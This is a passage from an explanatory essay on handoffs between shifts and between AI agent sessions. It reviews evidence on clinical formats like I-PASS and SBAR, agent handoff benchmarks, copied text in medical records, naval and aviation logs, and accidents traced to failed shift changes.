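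The evidence on harm is weaker than in the nine-hospital study because it comes from a survey of residents at the end of a rotation, and 58.6% of them responded. The residents also knew whether their hospital had introduced I-PASS, and those who had just spent months learning a better way to hand over may have been less inclined to blame a handoff when something went wrong. The study is better evidence that ordinary hospitals can get doctors to use the format, at least with outside coaches and monthly reviews.

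### Weaker results elsewhere

In *Use of structured handoff protocols for within-hospital unit transitions* (2025), McCarthy, Motala and colleagues searched for studies published since 2013 on 12 handoff formats. Only SBAR and I-PASS had more than one study measuring patient safety. McCarthy and colleagues rated the evidence that I-PASS reduces errors and harm as moderate, and the evidence for SBAR as low.

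Even the moderate rating should be treated with some caution. The reviewers initially rated the I-PASS evidence low because most of the studies only compare a hospital before and after it introduced the programme. They raised the rating partly because similar measures have worked in other fields, such as air travel, and partly because the studies had a clear theory and described how hospitals introduced the programme. Almost all the evidence on patient outcomes comes from the people who developed I-PASS. Two randomised trials tested it, and neither found a significant effect on patients.

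One of the two trials introduced a Spanish version of I-PASS in six children's intensive care units in Argentina. Staff followed the handoff procedure better afterwards, but harm to patients did not fall significantly. McCarthy and colleagues note that many outcomes in these trials, such as length of stay or deaths, are too insensitive to show the effect of a few missed messages. Some hospitals may also have left out parts of the training. These are reasonable defences, but it is still unclear whether I-PASS works when other people introduce it.

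A German trial came closer to testing headings alone. Doctors in seven intensive care wards received brief instructions, then used a tablet to fill in a version of SBAR with added read-back and risk headings. During the control periods, they used the same tablets to fill in a different checklist, which covered topics like vaccination and insurance. Across 1,038 admissions, the researchers found no significant difference in deaths, length of stay or returns to intensive care. Again, these are crude measures, and the control periods also had a checklist.

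The evidence for SBAR is similar. Müller and colleagues reviewed 11 studies that introduced it into routine care and measured a total of 26 patient outcomes. Eight outcomes improved significantly, 11 improved but were not tested statistically, six did not change significantly, and one got worse. The reviewers rated nine of the 11 studies as weak. In one of the better studies, set in anaesthesia departments, the share of incident reports due to communication failures fell from 31% to 11%. Müller and colleagues thought SBAR most promising for phone calls, and warned that a hospital that adopts an unproven format may stop working on the problem because it seems solved.

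Staff also find SBAR hard to keep up. McCarthy and colleagues describe a review of 28 studies in which large improvements in following SBAR occurred only in classrooms, while those on wards were small to moderate.

A small study from two Iranian hospitals separates the effect of the format from the effect of training better than most. In *The impact of a structured handover checklist for intraoperative staff shift changes*, Nasiri, Lotfi and colleagues (2021) studied mid-operation handoffs by scrubs, who handle the instruments at the table, and circulating staff, who move around the room. After a 30-minute training session, some handoffs went ahead as usual and others used a checklist on the operating room wall.

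Before the training, staff left out between 17% and 20% of the information they should have passed on. With training alone, scrubs left out 15.0% and circulating staff 16.9%, neither significantly better than before. With the checklist, they left out 12.1% and 14.0%, both significantly less than with training alone. The researchers think a list on the wall helps because staff who are interrupted can pick up where they stopped. Handoffs between scrubs took 128 seconds with the checklist, up from 92 before the training. This was a pilot with 40 staff, and the researchers did not assign handoffs at random, but it suggests that staff leave out less when they can see the list than when they have only been taught it.

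Listeners may not retain even a complete message. Ambulance crews usually have one chance to tell emergency staff about a patient, while those staff are already starting their own examination. Talbot and Bleetman, in *Retention of information by emergency department staff at ambulance handover*, measured how much the staff retained before and after one department introduced DeMIST, a set structure for the crew's spoken report. Staff accurately retained 56.6% of the information before and 49.2% after. A drop of this size in one department may not mean that DeMIST made retention worse, but there is no sign that it helped. It organized what the crew said but left the staff as busy as before.

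Reviews of the wider research are also mixed. AHRQ PSNet's *Meta-analyses of the effects of standardized handoff protocols* (2017) reports that a set of 2016 meta-analyses found that standard formats increase the amount of information passed on and improve patient outcomes. However, omissions can persist and handoffs can take longer. *Examining the impact of validated handover protocols on treatment outcomes*, a February 2025 review on patients with several severe injuries, covers 26 studies. Twelve of them used a standard format, including seven that used SBAR. An SBAR form improved communication in one study, while a custom checklist made no difference in another.

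Recent reviews have not settled which handoff format works best. *Exploring Communication Tools in Clinical Settings* (Chan, Poon and colleagues, 2026) found 17 studies of handoff training, 12 of which taught SBAR or a variant. Only one was randomised, and the reviewers concluded that no single format can yet be recommended for everyone. *Standardisation Strategies for Nursing Handovers in Paediatric Hospitalisation* (2026) notes that most of the evidence for SBAR comes from adult patients or mixed groups of staff. It also describes a simulation in which people using Flex 11, a set of cards with 11 categories, passed on more information than people using SBAR in the same amount of time.

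Sun, Chang and Tsai reported in *Changes in Nursing Students' Clinical Handover Performance Following ISBAR‐Structured Handover Simulation Teaching* (2026) that 57 nursing students scored higher on clarity and confidence after practising ISBAR, a version of SBAR. The study had no control group and did not measure patient safety.

### Fixed headings for agents

A developer can give an agent a template with almost no effort, without a workshop or poster campaign. An agent that receives the template in every session won't fall back into old habits as ward staff do. In *Benchmarking Task Takeover Across Agent Handoffs*, Li, Maeda and colleagues (2026) tested whether templates help, using HSC-Bench, a set of 1,039 tasks in which one model takes over another's unfinished work.

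For each task, GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, read the history up to the handoff and wrote a structured note of the relevant facts, commitments, completed actions and remaining work. The researchers compared this note with the end of the raw record, cut to the same number of tokens. The comparison shows what a successor gains from an organized selection of the whole history instead of only its last part. Six models served as successors.

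In 300 of the tasks, a coding agent had taken ten actions on a real software problem, and the successor had to name the files and lines of code that mattered. Li and colleagues scored the answers with line-F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of the named lines that are relevant) and recall *R* (the share of the relevant lines that the successor named):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

A score of 1 is perfect. In one task, GPT-5.4 named 44 lines, 41 of which were among the 55 relevant ones. Its precision was 41/44, its recall 41/55 and its F1 about 0.83. That was unusually good compared with the averages below.

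The other 739 tasks were invented and tested whether the successor could carry on properly. In one kind, an agent has already changed the delivery address on a customer's order, and the successor must report the state of the order without changing the address again. In another, the user settles on a plan and then changes the region it applies to, so the successor must keep the plan and update the region. In a third, the successor reports on a half-finished coding job, including failed attempts. Each task has 8 to 17 yes-or-no criteria, and the continuation score is the percentage the successor meets.

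| Successor | Line-F1, recent transcript | Line-F1, structured note | Continuation, recent transcript | Continuation, structured note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.075 | 0.229 | 89.7 | 92.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.121 | 0.263 | 87.2 | 91.1 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.033 | 0.189 | 85.3 | 89.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.089 | 0.250 | 86.7 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 0.147 | 0.261 | 78.0 | 85.8 |
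| Kimi K2 | 0.031 | 0.192 | 82.8 | 79.5 |

The structured note made every model much better at finding the relevant code. Much of this gain comes from the choice of what to keep. In 217 of the 300 tasks, the first agent had come across a relevant file early on, but the recent transcript no longer included it. Every model gained most on these tasks. Where the first agent had come across relevant files, the structured notes kept 93.0% of their paths on average, compared with 12.6% for the recent transcripts. Free prose drawn from the whole history might also have kept many of these paths, but Li and colleagues did not test that for code.

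When GPT-5.4 was the successor on the 739 continuation tasks, a narrative summary of the same length scored 87.3, below both the structured note (92.8) and the recent transcript (89.7). GPT-5.4 met every criterion on 52.1% of tasks with the structured note and 42.8% with the summary.

Part of this gap comes from the set-up. The length limit cut off 284 of the 739 summaries. For the coding reports, the model writing the structured notes also had the names of the fields that the successor had to fill in. On the 429 tasks with neither problem, structured notes still scored 3.0 points higher (95% interval 2.1 to 4.0). This is better evidence for fixed headings than the experiment on handoff debt, in which structured and free notes did about equally well.

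The two experiments measured different things, which may explain the disagreement. KC and Budathoki checked whether the successor's repair worked. Most of the criteria in the continuation tasks concern whether the successor fills in each field of a report correctly, and a note sorted into facts and completed actions is well suited to that. The hospital studies have the same weakness, a measure that favors the format being tested, when they train people to include the five I-PASS elements and then count how many handoffs include them.

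The results also depend on small grading choices. All six models met every criterion more often with the structured note than with the recent transcript, by 7 to 12 percentage points. When Li and colleagues also required the successor to give the correct order status in a second field, GPT-5.4 still did better with the structured note, but the other five models did worse, although only Qwen's drop was clearly more than chance.

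Headings improved the reporting of some kinds of information but worsened that of others. Averaged across the models, successors given the structured note reported completed actions correctly in 87.3% of cases, up from 77.3%, and detailed test results in 38.9%, up from 12.6%. But they reported a running total correctly in 68.4% of cases, down from 75.0%.

An agent can receive a correct record and still redo finished work. In 19 of the order tasks, both the structured note and the transcript showed that the address change was done. The six models took over these tasks 114 times with each kind of record. They repeated the change twice with the structured note and never with the transcript. Two cases are too few to attribute the difference to the format.

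Kimi K2 was the exception on the continuation tasks. Its average score fell by 3.3 points with the structured note, rising by 6.1 on the conversations but falling by 9.4 on the order tasks. Yet it also met every criterion on 67 more tasks than before, so it must have done considerably worse on some of the others. Li and colleagues do not explain why. The note also helped different models on different tasks. It improved the score of at least one model on 536 of the 739 tasks, but improved the scores of all six on only 48. A developer who picks a template because it worked with one model should therefore test it again with the model that will read the notes.

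Nobody seems to have tested the I-PASS headings themselves on agents. The structured notes in HSC-Bench have close equivalents of the patient summary and the action list, but their four categories include nothing like contingency plans. For the agent moving a library's catalogue, a contingency plan might read, "If the number of titles drops by more than 50 after you merge duplicates, restore the backup." A successor with only a list of remaining work might keep merging despite the drop.

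## What is lost when each note is written from the last one

KC and Budathoki studied a single handoff, and so did HSC-Bench, but longer work involves many. A patient who spends a week in hospital goes through 14 shift changes if the staff work 12-hour shifts, and the C compiler that Claude built took roughly 2,000 sessions. From the second handoff on, part of every note retells an earlier one.

### Five handoffs in a row

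*An experimental comparison of handover methods* (Bhabra, Mackeith and colleagues, 2007) tested how much clinical information survived when junior doctors handed over 12 simulated patients to each other five times in succession. After the fifth handoff, 2.5% of the information remained when doctors only talked, 85.5% when they also took notes, and 99% when they passed on a printed sheet with all the details.

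If every handoff lost the same share of the information, talking kept a little under half each time and note-taking kept about 97%. A 3% loss would be hard to notice at a single shift change, but after 20 shift changes only a little over half of the information would remain.

An earlier pilot study with nurses gave a much worse result for notes. *Clinical Handover Literature Review* (Wong, Yee and Turner, 2008) reports that in this 2005 study by Pothier and colleagues, all the information was lost within three handoffs when nurses relied on speech alone, while note-taking preserved 31% after five. A typed sheet again lost almost nothing. Both studies involved David Pothier and compared the same three methods, so the gap between 31% and 85.5% suggests that the value of notes depends heavily on who takes them and how researchers score them.

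The 99% for the printed sheet measures copying, because the fifth doctor read the same words as the first. Someone had already written everything down, and no doctor had to decide what to keep. Bhabra and colleagues caution that the method relies on regular updates to the sheet, which are harder to make on a busy ward than with simulated patients.

Their result has changed in the retelling. The Royal College of Physicians' *Acute care toolkit 1* (2011) described the percentages as what happens over a typical weekend and credited the 99% to a "standardised proforma", or fixed format. But the experiment was a simulation, and the sheet it used was already complete.

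### Players who leave messages

The doctors in these experiments passed on facts that somebody had given them. When people have to find things out as they go, a chain can gain knowledge as well as lose it.

*Learning to solve complex tasks by growing knowledge culturally across generations* (Tessler, Madeano and colleagues, 2021) tested this with ten simple Atari-style video games. In one, the player must pick up a key and reach a door while avoiding monsters. The 80 players, arranged in ten chains of eight, knew only which keys to press and had to work out the rest. Each had two lives per game, then wrote a message for the next player to read before starting. The text box already contained the message they had inherited, which they could edit or leave alone. Part of their bonus depended on how well the next player did.

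The first players in each chain completed almost 20 levels across the ten games, and each later generation completed about 1.5 more on average. Tessler and colleagues compared the chains with people who played the games alone with unlimited lives. In most games, the average chain reached the same highest level as the average solo player, after roughly the same number of lives.

One bad player did little lasting damage. When a player who failed the first level followed one who had beaten the whole game, the next player often mastered the game again because the message had survived. Players who did well made more edits than those who did badly. The typical message grew from two sentences to six, but length did not help the next player. Concrete statements about how the game worked and what to do helped most, while remarks about the writer's own experiences or ignorance had no clear effect.

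The comparison is not strict, because the solo players came from an earlier experiment on a different recruitment site. They also continued from the level they had reached, while each new player in a chain started again from the first level. Tessler and colleagues also could not tell whether chains would do as well if every player had to write a fresh message.

### Eight agents against one

Liu adapted the design for AI agents in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood* (November 2026). It addresses a problem with most tests of handoff notes, where it is hard to tell whether the writer of a note left out something important or never knew it.

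Liu built 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. At each turn, the agent reads a screen and replies with up to five short actions. It has to work out the goal itself. Its life ends when it reaches the goal, runs out of moves or triggers a rule that stops everything. A row of five marks on the screen shows its progress, and its score is the highest mark it reaches, from 0 to 5.

One world has two dials, two buttons and four lamps. The states of two of the lamps (off, dim, bright or blinking) show how to set the dials. One button starts a timed operation and earns the first mark. The other completes it, but only if the dials are set correctly and the agent has made one other move between the two presses. If the agent does not complete the operation within three moves, everything stops. After four completions, the agent has all five marks.

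Liu used made-up names in each world, so a model could not guess the rules or recall them from training. Each world has 16 versions with the same rules but different layouts and starting values, and every life uses a new one. A note that explains a rule therefore helps every time, while a list of winning moves is almost useless to the next player.

Each world has a complete list of its rules, broken into five to eight facts, and a designer's note that states them all in at most 300 characters (about 50 words). Liu kept a world only if a fairly weak model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, usually succeeded with the designer's note and usually failed without it. In the 56 worlds that passed, the model reached the goal in 95.8% of lives with the note and 0.6% without.

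Liu then compared six conditions. Two are single lives, which set the ends of the scale. The other four are sequences of eight lives, and each sequence meets the same versions of each world in the same order.

| Condition | What the agent has when it plays | What the writer of a note can read |
|---|---|---|
| Solo | Nothing | No note |
| Oracle | The designer's note | No note |
| Relay | A 300-character note from the previous agent | The note it inherited and its own life |
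| Compaction relay | A 300-character note from the previous agent | The same, plus the records of all earlier lives |
| Record relay | The records of all earlier lives | No note |
| Memory | Its own full history, since one agent plays all eight lives | No note |

A record contains the screens and actions of a life but not the agent's reasoning. The relay is the ordinary chain of handoffs. The agent in the memory condition corresponds to the solo players with unlimited lives. Handoff loss is how much worse a chain of successors does than one worker who keeps the whole history. Liu measures it as the difference between the memory and relay scores, averaged over lives five to eight, when the agents have had time to learn.

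All six models did worse in the chain:

| Model | Solo | Relay | Memory | Oracle | Handoff loss | Lives one agent needs to match the chain's eighth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.21 | 4.12 | 4.57 | 4.99 | 0.44 | 4.0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.96 | 3.77 | 4.41 | 4.96 | 0.64 | 4.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 1.41 | 2.40 | 3.07 | 4.68 | 0.67 | 3.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.30 | 1.94 | 2.52 | 4.61 | 0.59 | 2.5 |
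| GPT-6 Luna | 1.25 | 1.87 | 2.13 | 4.62 | 0.26 | 3.9 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (31 worlds) | 1.12 | 1.79 | 2.22 | 4.89 | 0.43 | 3.0 |

For most models, a chain of eight agents ended up scoring about the same as a single agent did after four lives. The chains' scores were still rising at the eighth life, but they learned more slowly than the single agents.

The loss also looks larger or smaller depending on how much the model learned. GPT-6.1 Sol gained 2.45 marks from its full history (4.41 minus 1.96), so its loss of 0.64 marks means that 26% of what it learned did not get through the notes. The share was 19% for GPT-6 Astra and 48% for GPT-5.6 Luna. GPT-6 Luna learned less than GPT-5.6 Luna but lost only 30%, so a model that learns more from its own history does not always pass on a larger share.

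### Splitting the loss into three parts

A relay differs from a single agent with its full memory in three ways. A new agent takes over, the past has to fit into 300 characters, and each note is written by an agent that has seen only the last note and one life. The two remaining conditions separate these effects. With *M* for the memory score, *F* for record relay, *C* for compaction relay and *R* for relay, the loss is

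*M* − *R* = (*M* − *F*) + (*F* − *C*) + (*C* − *R*)

The equation is true of any four numbers, since *F* and *C* cancel out. It is informative here because each bracket compares two conditions that differ in one respect. *M* − *F* is the loss from changing the agent, because a fresh agent with the complete record differs from the memory agent only in not having gone through the recorded events. *F* − *C* is the loss from compressing the full record once. *C* − *R* is the loss from compressing repeatedly, with each note built on the one before.

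Liu ran all four sequences on the ten worlds where each model's loss was largest. For GPT-6.1 Sol the scores were *M* = 4.24, *F* = 4.29, *C* = 3.47 and *R* = 1.65, which gives

4.24 − 1.65 = (4.24 − 4.29) + (4.29 − 3.47) + (3.47 − 1.65)

2.59 = −0.05 + 0.82 + 1.82

Changing the agent did not lower the score, as fresh agents did very slightly better. Fitting the whole record into 300 characters lowered it by 0.82 marks. The remaining 1.82 marks, or 70% of the loss, came from writing each note without access to the earlier lives.

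GPT-6 Astra lost 1.08 marks to repeated compression, which Liu reports as 82% of the total loss. That total is a net figure, because Astra's fresh agents scored half a mark higher with the full record than the single agent did with its own memory, which offset part of the loss from compressing once. Measured against Astra's score with the full record, repeated compression accounts for about 60% of the shortfall. The weaker GPT-5.6 Terra lost 0.81 marks to repeated compression and 0.92 to compressing once, so it struggled to summarise even a complete record.

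Choosing the ten worst worlds probably exaggerates the loss from repeated compression. The relay will have done badly on some of them by chance, and a new set of runs would do better on those worlds whatever the writer could read. Liu's results for GPT-6.1 Sol on all 56 worlds avoid this problem. Giving the writer the full record raised the score from 3.77 to 4.16, a gain of 0.39 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.64). This is smaller than the gain on the ten worst worlds, but it still recovers about 60% of the 0.64 marks lost.

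### Why a chain gets stuck

In an invented example from the world with the dials, an agent presses the first button and turns the right dial three times, and everything stops. It writes, "Don't turn the right dial after pressing the first button." Its successor turns the left dial three times instead, and everything stops again. It writes, "Don't turn either dial after pressing the first button." Both notes are wrong. Someone with both records could see that everything stopped exactly three moves after the button each time, but the third agent has only a warning about dials, which leaves out the number of moves.

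Liu's explanation is that notes record conclusions, and a rule that takes several lives to work out is not yet a conclusion when most of the notes are written. The writer leaves out the observations that would eventually reveal the rule because it cannot know they matter. The Chicago interns, by contrast, knew the important facts and believed they had passed them on.

The scores fit this account. GPT-6.1 Sol lost almost nothing (0.03 marks) on the 13 worlds it could solve alone within two lives. It lost 0.62 on the 20 worlds that took it three or four lives, and 1.01 on the 23 that took it longer or that it never solved. When one life is enough to find the rules, the writer only has to state them. Weaker models lost most on other kinds of worlds, which the strongest models found easy, and lost little on those they themselves could hardly learn at all. So a better model may only move the problem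 to harder work.

Liu tested what the notes contained by having a model answer multiple-choice questions about each world's facts using only the note. In the relay, GPT-6.1 Sol's notes had 30% of the facts right after the first life and 50% by the fifth, and then stopped improving. From one note to the next, Sol kept 89% of the correct facts, corrected 16% of the wrong ones and repeated 60%. It added only 14% of the missing facts. Wrong facts were rare, at 6% in the later notes, so most of the shortfall was missing information. GPT-6 Astra's figures were similar.

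Liu concludes that chains preserve conclusions well but seldom reach new ones. But even when notes keep 89% of their correct facts at each handoff, the losses add up over many handoffs. At these average rates, a note with 50 of 100 facts right would lose five or six of them at the next handoff and gain about as many, which may be why the notes stopped improving at half.

Later notes were more accurate when their writers had the full record. On the 12 worlds that Liu graded for GPT-6.1 Sol, these notes had 47% of the facts right, compared with 24% in the ordinary relay, and the model supplied missing facts twice as often. The relay's figure is well below 50% because most of these worlds had a high loss.

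### Longer notes and better instructions

Liu also tried to improve the notes without giving writers the record. More room helped on GPT-6.1 Sol's ten worst worlds, where the relay scored 1.65 with 300 characters, 2.48 with 600 and 3.83 with 1,500, but 3,000 brought no further gain.

Changing the instructions did little to raise scores. When Liu asked the model to revise the inherited note, as Tessler's players did, it scored 1.98 instead of 1.65. A ledger of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open scored 1.57, and at 600 characters it did worse than a plain request (1.95 against 2.48). At 1,500 characters, asking the writer to mark what it had verified and record what it could not explain scored 3.49, against 3.83 for the plain request. The ledger's fixed format failed where the structured notes in HSC-Bench succeeded, probably because the writer of those notes had the whole history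 to organise.

Liu advises developers to keep the raw record outside the context window and give it to whoever writes the next summary, and to allow longer notes where that is impossible. Liu's results support longer notes more strongly than this order suggests. For GPT-6.1 Sol, an ordinary note of 1,500 characters scored higher (3.83) than a 300-character note written from the full record (3.47), and for the other two models the methods scored about the same. Longer notes also don't require the writer to read the full record, which won't fit into the writer's context window either when a project lasts for weeks.

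The notes in the experiment on handoff debt were a couple of thousand characters long, so some of the loss Liu found may come from a limit much tighter than developers normally set. But Liu's worlds have at most eight facts each. In a large software project even a long note leaves most things out, so a limit of 1,500 characters there may be as restrictive as 300 in Liu's worlds.

Liu acknowledges that the worlds are small and artificial, and doesn't claim that the size of the loss carries over to software engineering. The two extra chains were expensive, so Liu mostly ran them where the loss was concentrated. The models come from only two providers. A model graded the notes, but two different graders agreed on 91% of judgments, and the agents' scores support the same conclusions without the grading.

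It is too early to say that people hand over better than agents. Tessler's human chains kept pace with individuals and Liu's agent chains did not, but the human players had two lives each instead of one, inherited a message they could edit, and played the same game as their predecessor instead of a new version of it. The length limits on messages also differed, since six sentences would often exceed 300 characters. Having people play Liu's worlds, through the graphical interface Liu has built, would settle the question.

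### Copied text in hospital records

Doctors often start a patient's daily note from a copy of yesterday's. Very little gets lost this way, but old statements can stay in the record after they stop being true.

Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, measured how much of the text in patients' notes repeats earlier notes. They analyzed all 104 million notes that staff at Penn Medicine, a group of hospitals and clinics in Pennsylvania, wrote about adult patients between 2015 and 2020. A program marked text as duplicated if the same ten words in a row had appeared earlier in the patient's notes. It marked 50.1% of all words, and the share rose from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020. Slightly over half of the duplicated text repeated the same author's earlier notes, and the rest repeated someone else's.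 The method misses paraphrases and counts standard template phrases that nobody copied from an earlier note.

Steinkamp and colleagues attribute the copying to the software rather than to careless staff. The software requires a new document for every visit or every day in hospital, but some information remains true and important for weeks. Copying it into the latest note keeps it where colleagues will look, and banning copying would scatter it across dozens of old notes. But copying can also spread an error through a record until nobody can correct every copy. The researchers would prefer a single document that the whole team edits, with earlier versions stored in the background. Tessler's players edited a shared message in much the same way, and an agent's progress file in git also works like this.

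*The Growing Use of Copy-Paste* (Grattan, Florig and colleagues, 2026) looked for such errors in a medical intensive care unit. The share of copied text in residents' notes rose from 42% in 2017 to 56% in 2022, while the share they typed or dictated themselves fell from 18% to 9%. A reviewer compared the copied passages in 173 notes with drug records, scans and orders from the previous 24 hours, and found 521 errors, with at least one in 86% of the notes. One note read "No new imaging", copied from two days earlier, although the patient had had two X-rays in the past day. Another described a heart drug as being stopped when the team had already restarted it.

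Most of the errors (61%) were omissions, such as an antibiotic that the patient was receiving but the plan did not mention. Clearly outdated statements made up only 11%, but they were the one kind of error that became more common as the share of copied text rose. A single reviewer did all the checking. The reviewer did not check what residents had typed themselves, so the study can't show whether copying produces more errors than typing.

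People who notice an error in a copied note may still leave it there. Lee, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Electronic Health Record Workflows in Acute Care Surgery*, spent about 100 hours watching surgical staff at a teaching hospital. One resident had recorded the removal of a patient's feeding tube, but the same note still contained the previous day's text, which had the tube in place. The resident found it tedious to check and edit the copied text every time. A surgeon read that a wound had been "closed with staples", knew that this was wrong, and had no time to correct it. Another said that errors in copied notes compound because nobody has time to edit every page.

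Software that listens to a consultation and drafts the note could reduce the need to copy, since it starts from the conversation instead of yesterday's note. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* reports less copied text in emergency department notes written with such a tool. The researchers did not check whether the notes were accurate.

It is harder to show that stale text has injured patients. Grattan and colleagues did not study harm, but they cite research that links heavy copying to hospital readmissions and to infections caught in hospital. Steinkamp and colleagues found that longer records contain more duplicated text. Very ill patients have long records and often return to hospital, so this link could appear even if copying did no harm. Grattan and colleagues also cite more persuasive evidence that banning copy-paste reduced readmissions,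 though bans have not proved a lasting way to stop staff from copying.

The written sign-outs doctors give the next shift provide more direct evidence that errors persist. In a 2007 paper, Arora and colleagues, who had interviewed the Chicago interns, compared sign-outs with the medication lists in 165 patients' charts. According to a summary by Wong and colleagues, 27% of the medication entries in the charts did not match the sign-out. Of the original errors, 63% lasted beyond the first day, and the researchers rated 54% as potentially causing moderate or severe harm.

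## Ship, flight and control-room logs

When a doctor copies a sentence from yesterday's note, it loses its date, and the next reader can't tell when it was last true. A running log avoids this because each entry keeps its own time and nobody rewrites it the next day. Ships, aircraft and control rooms all keep such logs, and navies have written detailed rules for them.

### A ship's deck log

A US Navy ship's deck log is its official daily record, kept in chronological order and divided by watch, a duty period that usually lasts four hours. Under the U.S. Navy's *Preparing, Maintaining and Submitting the Ship's Deck Log*, a 1986 instruction amended up to 1994, the quartermaster of the watch writes down each event as it happens. The officer of the deck, who is in charge during the watch, supervises the entries and signs below the last one. The navigator checks the log every day, the captain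 approves it every month, and the original goes permanently to the Navy's historical centre.

Some log entries are required even when nothing has happened. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Preparation of Cutter Logs* (2025) requires a ship at sea to log its position at 0800, 1200 and 2000 and the weather every hour, so a reader can tell a quiet night from one when nobody kept the log. The Coast Guard also lists 80 kinds of event that a crew must record, from fires and injuries to strange birds and driftwood. Crews can leave out routine events, but a sailor who isn't sure whether to log something must log it. People writing handoff notes tend instead to leave out whatever seems unimportant.

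Courts may use these logs as evidence, so nobody may erase an entry. In a handwritten Coast Guard log, the writer draws one line through a mistake and initials the margin. If the writer forgot something, an asterisk goes where the entry should have been, and the entry itself goes in the next free space. An invented night watch might look like this:

> 0412 Sighted fishing vessel ahead, 6 miles. \*
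>
> 0431 Changed course to ~~058~~ 085. (JM)
>
> \* LATE ENTRY 0420: Fishing vessel is showing no lights.

A reader can see that JM first wrote 058, which somebody may already have copied or acted on, and that the remark about the lights was entered after the change of course. If the two vessels had collided, an investigator would want to know both.

Navy rules also require the writer of a log entry to change it if the captain orders, unless the writer thinks the change is wrong. In that case the captain adds separate, signed remarks, so both versions stay in the log. A progress file that each agent session may overwrite lacks this protection, although git keeps the earlier versions.

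### Rough logs and fair copies

Surviving ship's logs are often copies. Sailors write a draft during the day, called the rough log, and use it to make the official version, called the smooth log or fair copy. According to the National Archives' *Other Logs*, they may change a rough log freely, but a correction to a smooth log must be signed by its authorised keeper and leave the old entry legible.

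On merchant ships of the early 19th century, the officers on watch wrote the day's information on a slate. Stein (1992), in *Logbook (1828)*, explains that before copying the slate into the logbook, the first mate showed it to the master, who could correct it or add to it. This let a second person catch mistakes while everyone still remembered the day.

Writers can also leave things out when they copy notes into a log. US Navy deck logs often draw on the quartermaster's notebook, according to the National Archives' *An Introduction to Navy Deck Logs*. The Navy keeps the deck log permanently but destroys the notebook after about one to three years, so anything the copyist left out is lost. Under the 1986 instruction, crews should not need to rewrite log sheets. If a handwritten Coast Guard log becomes illegible, the person who made the entries must rewrite it.

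Even a careful deck log gives few explanations. *What is a Deck Log?*, a US Navy guide for researchers, says that deck logs are not narratives and do not explain a ship's operations. They rarely name individual sailors. When a ship is in a shipyard, the log shows that it is there but not what work the yard is doing. A successor could read in the log that the ship changed course at 0431 without learning why.

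On certain special operations, the Navy deliberately keeps operational details out of the log. The crew must still record the order to omit them and the start and end of the operation, so later readers know that details are missing and roughly what period they cover.

### Open defects and the pilots' log

Flight crews use an aircraft's technical log, usually called a maintenance log in the US, to tell the next crew about unresolved faults. Under section 135.65 of the US aviation regulations, which covers smaller commercial operators, the captain must record every mechanical fault noticed in flight. A mechanic who repairs the fault or defers the repair must record that too. Before the next flight, the captain must find out the status of each fault the previous crew reported.

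A pilot might write, "Right landing light does not work." The mechanic has no spare, so he writes, "Repair deferred. Replace by 14 June." Airlines have an approved list of equipment that an aircraft can safely fly without, usually with a time limit for each repair. The fault stays open, with that date, until someone signs for the new light. A ship's deck log has no equivalent, so an entry about a broken pump is followed by later entries whether or not anyone has fixed the pump.

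The system depends on somebody reporting a fault, so a pilot may not learn from it that mechanics had part of the tail off the night before.

### Forty-seven screws

On 11 September 1991, Continental Express flight 2574 broke up in the air near Eagle Lake, Texas, killing all 14 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board traced the crash to a shift change in a Houston hangar. Its report, *Continental Express Flight 2574 In-Flight Structural Breakup* (1992), reconstructs the night of the shift change almost minute by minute.

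The aircraft was due for new deice boots, the rubber strips that break ice off the front edges of the tail. To change a boot, mechanics remove the whole front edge on that side. About 47 screws on top and as many underneath hold it in place. The night shift was supposed to do the job, but an evening supervisor decided to give them a head start. Two mechanics began on the right side. An inspector climbed up to help, removed the top screws on the right, then walked across and removed the top screws on the left.

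The next shift needed to know that the top screws on the left were out. It had several chances to find out:

| Where the information could have passed | What happened |
|---|---|
| Work cards, with space on the back for unfinished work | The evening supervisor never gave them to the mechanics, because they were in the night shift's package |
| Inspectors' turnover sheet | The evening inspector made his entry at 22:30, but the night inspector had read the sheet at 22:05 |
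| Conversation between supervisors | The night supervisor asked the evening supervisor of a different aircraft whether work had started on the left side, and he answered "No" |
| Conversation between mechanics | An evening mechanic briefed a night mechanic who did not get the job. He briefed another, who later did not recall it |
| Pilots' log book | The airline did not normally enter scheduled maintenance there |

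The night supervisor had seen the inspector lying on the left side of the tail at about 22:00. After hearing "No", he decided to change only the right boot that night and send the new left one back to stock. His mechanics finished the right side outside the hangar, in the dark. A night inspector climbed up to help them and did not notice the empty holes on the left, which nobody could see from the ground.

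The first flight of the morning, to Laredo, went normally. On the way back the aircraft descended faster, and the left front edge tore off at about 11,500 feet.

On the turnover sheet, the inspector wrote only that he had "helped the mechanic remove the deice boots". This recorded his work rather than the state of the aircraft, and not very accurately, since the left boot was still on. He did not mention the screws or which side they came from. The 25 minutes between the reading and the writing of the sheet therefore do not fully explain why his successor did not know that the left edge was loose. His successor might have asked a question after reading the entry, but the entry alone would not have told him.

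The NTSB found that the airline's handover procedures were clear and adequate, but that staff had not followed them. It concluded that the accident would most likely not have happened if any one of four evening-shift members had passed the information on properly. It also blamed the airline's management and the regulator, because more than one person had skipped the procedures. The NTSB wanted airlines to tell pilots about significant maintenance before a flight. If the pilots had been told, they could not have seen the top of the tail themselves, but they could have asked someone to go up and look.

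### A short entry at Texas City

The night shift at BP's Texas City refinery had started filling a distillation tower with raffinate, a flammable liquid, during a restart after maintenance. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) investigated the events that followed on 23 March 2005.

The night shift logged little more than that they had brought some raffinate into the unit. The operator who had filled it left early, so the shift-change conversation was short and did not include him. The day shift needed to know how full the tower and its pipes already were, and where the liquid should go when they resumed pumping.

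The day shift resumed filling the tower. For more than three hours they pumped liquid in without letting any out, because an operator had closed the valve that should have drained it. The 170-foot tower overflowed, and the liquid escaped from a stack and exploded, killing 15 people.

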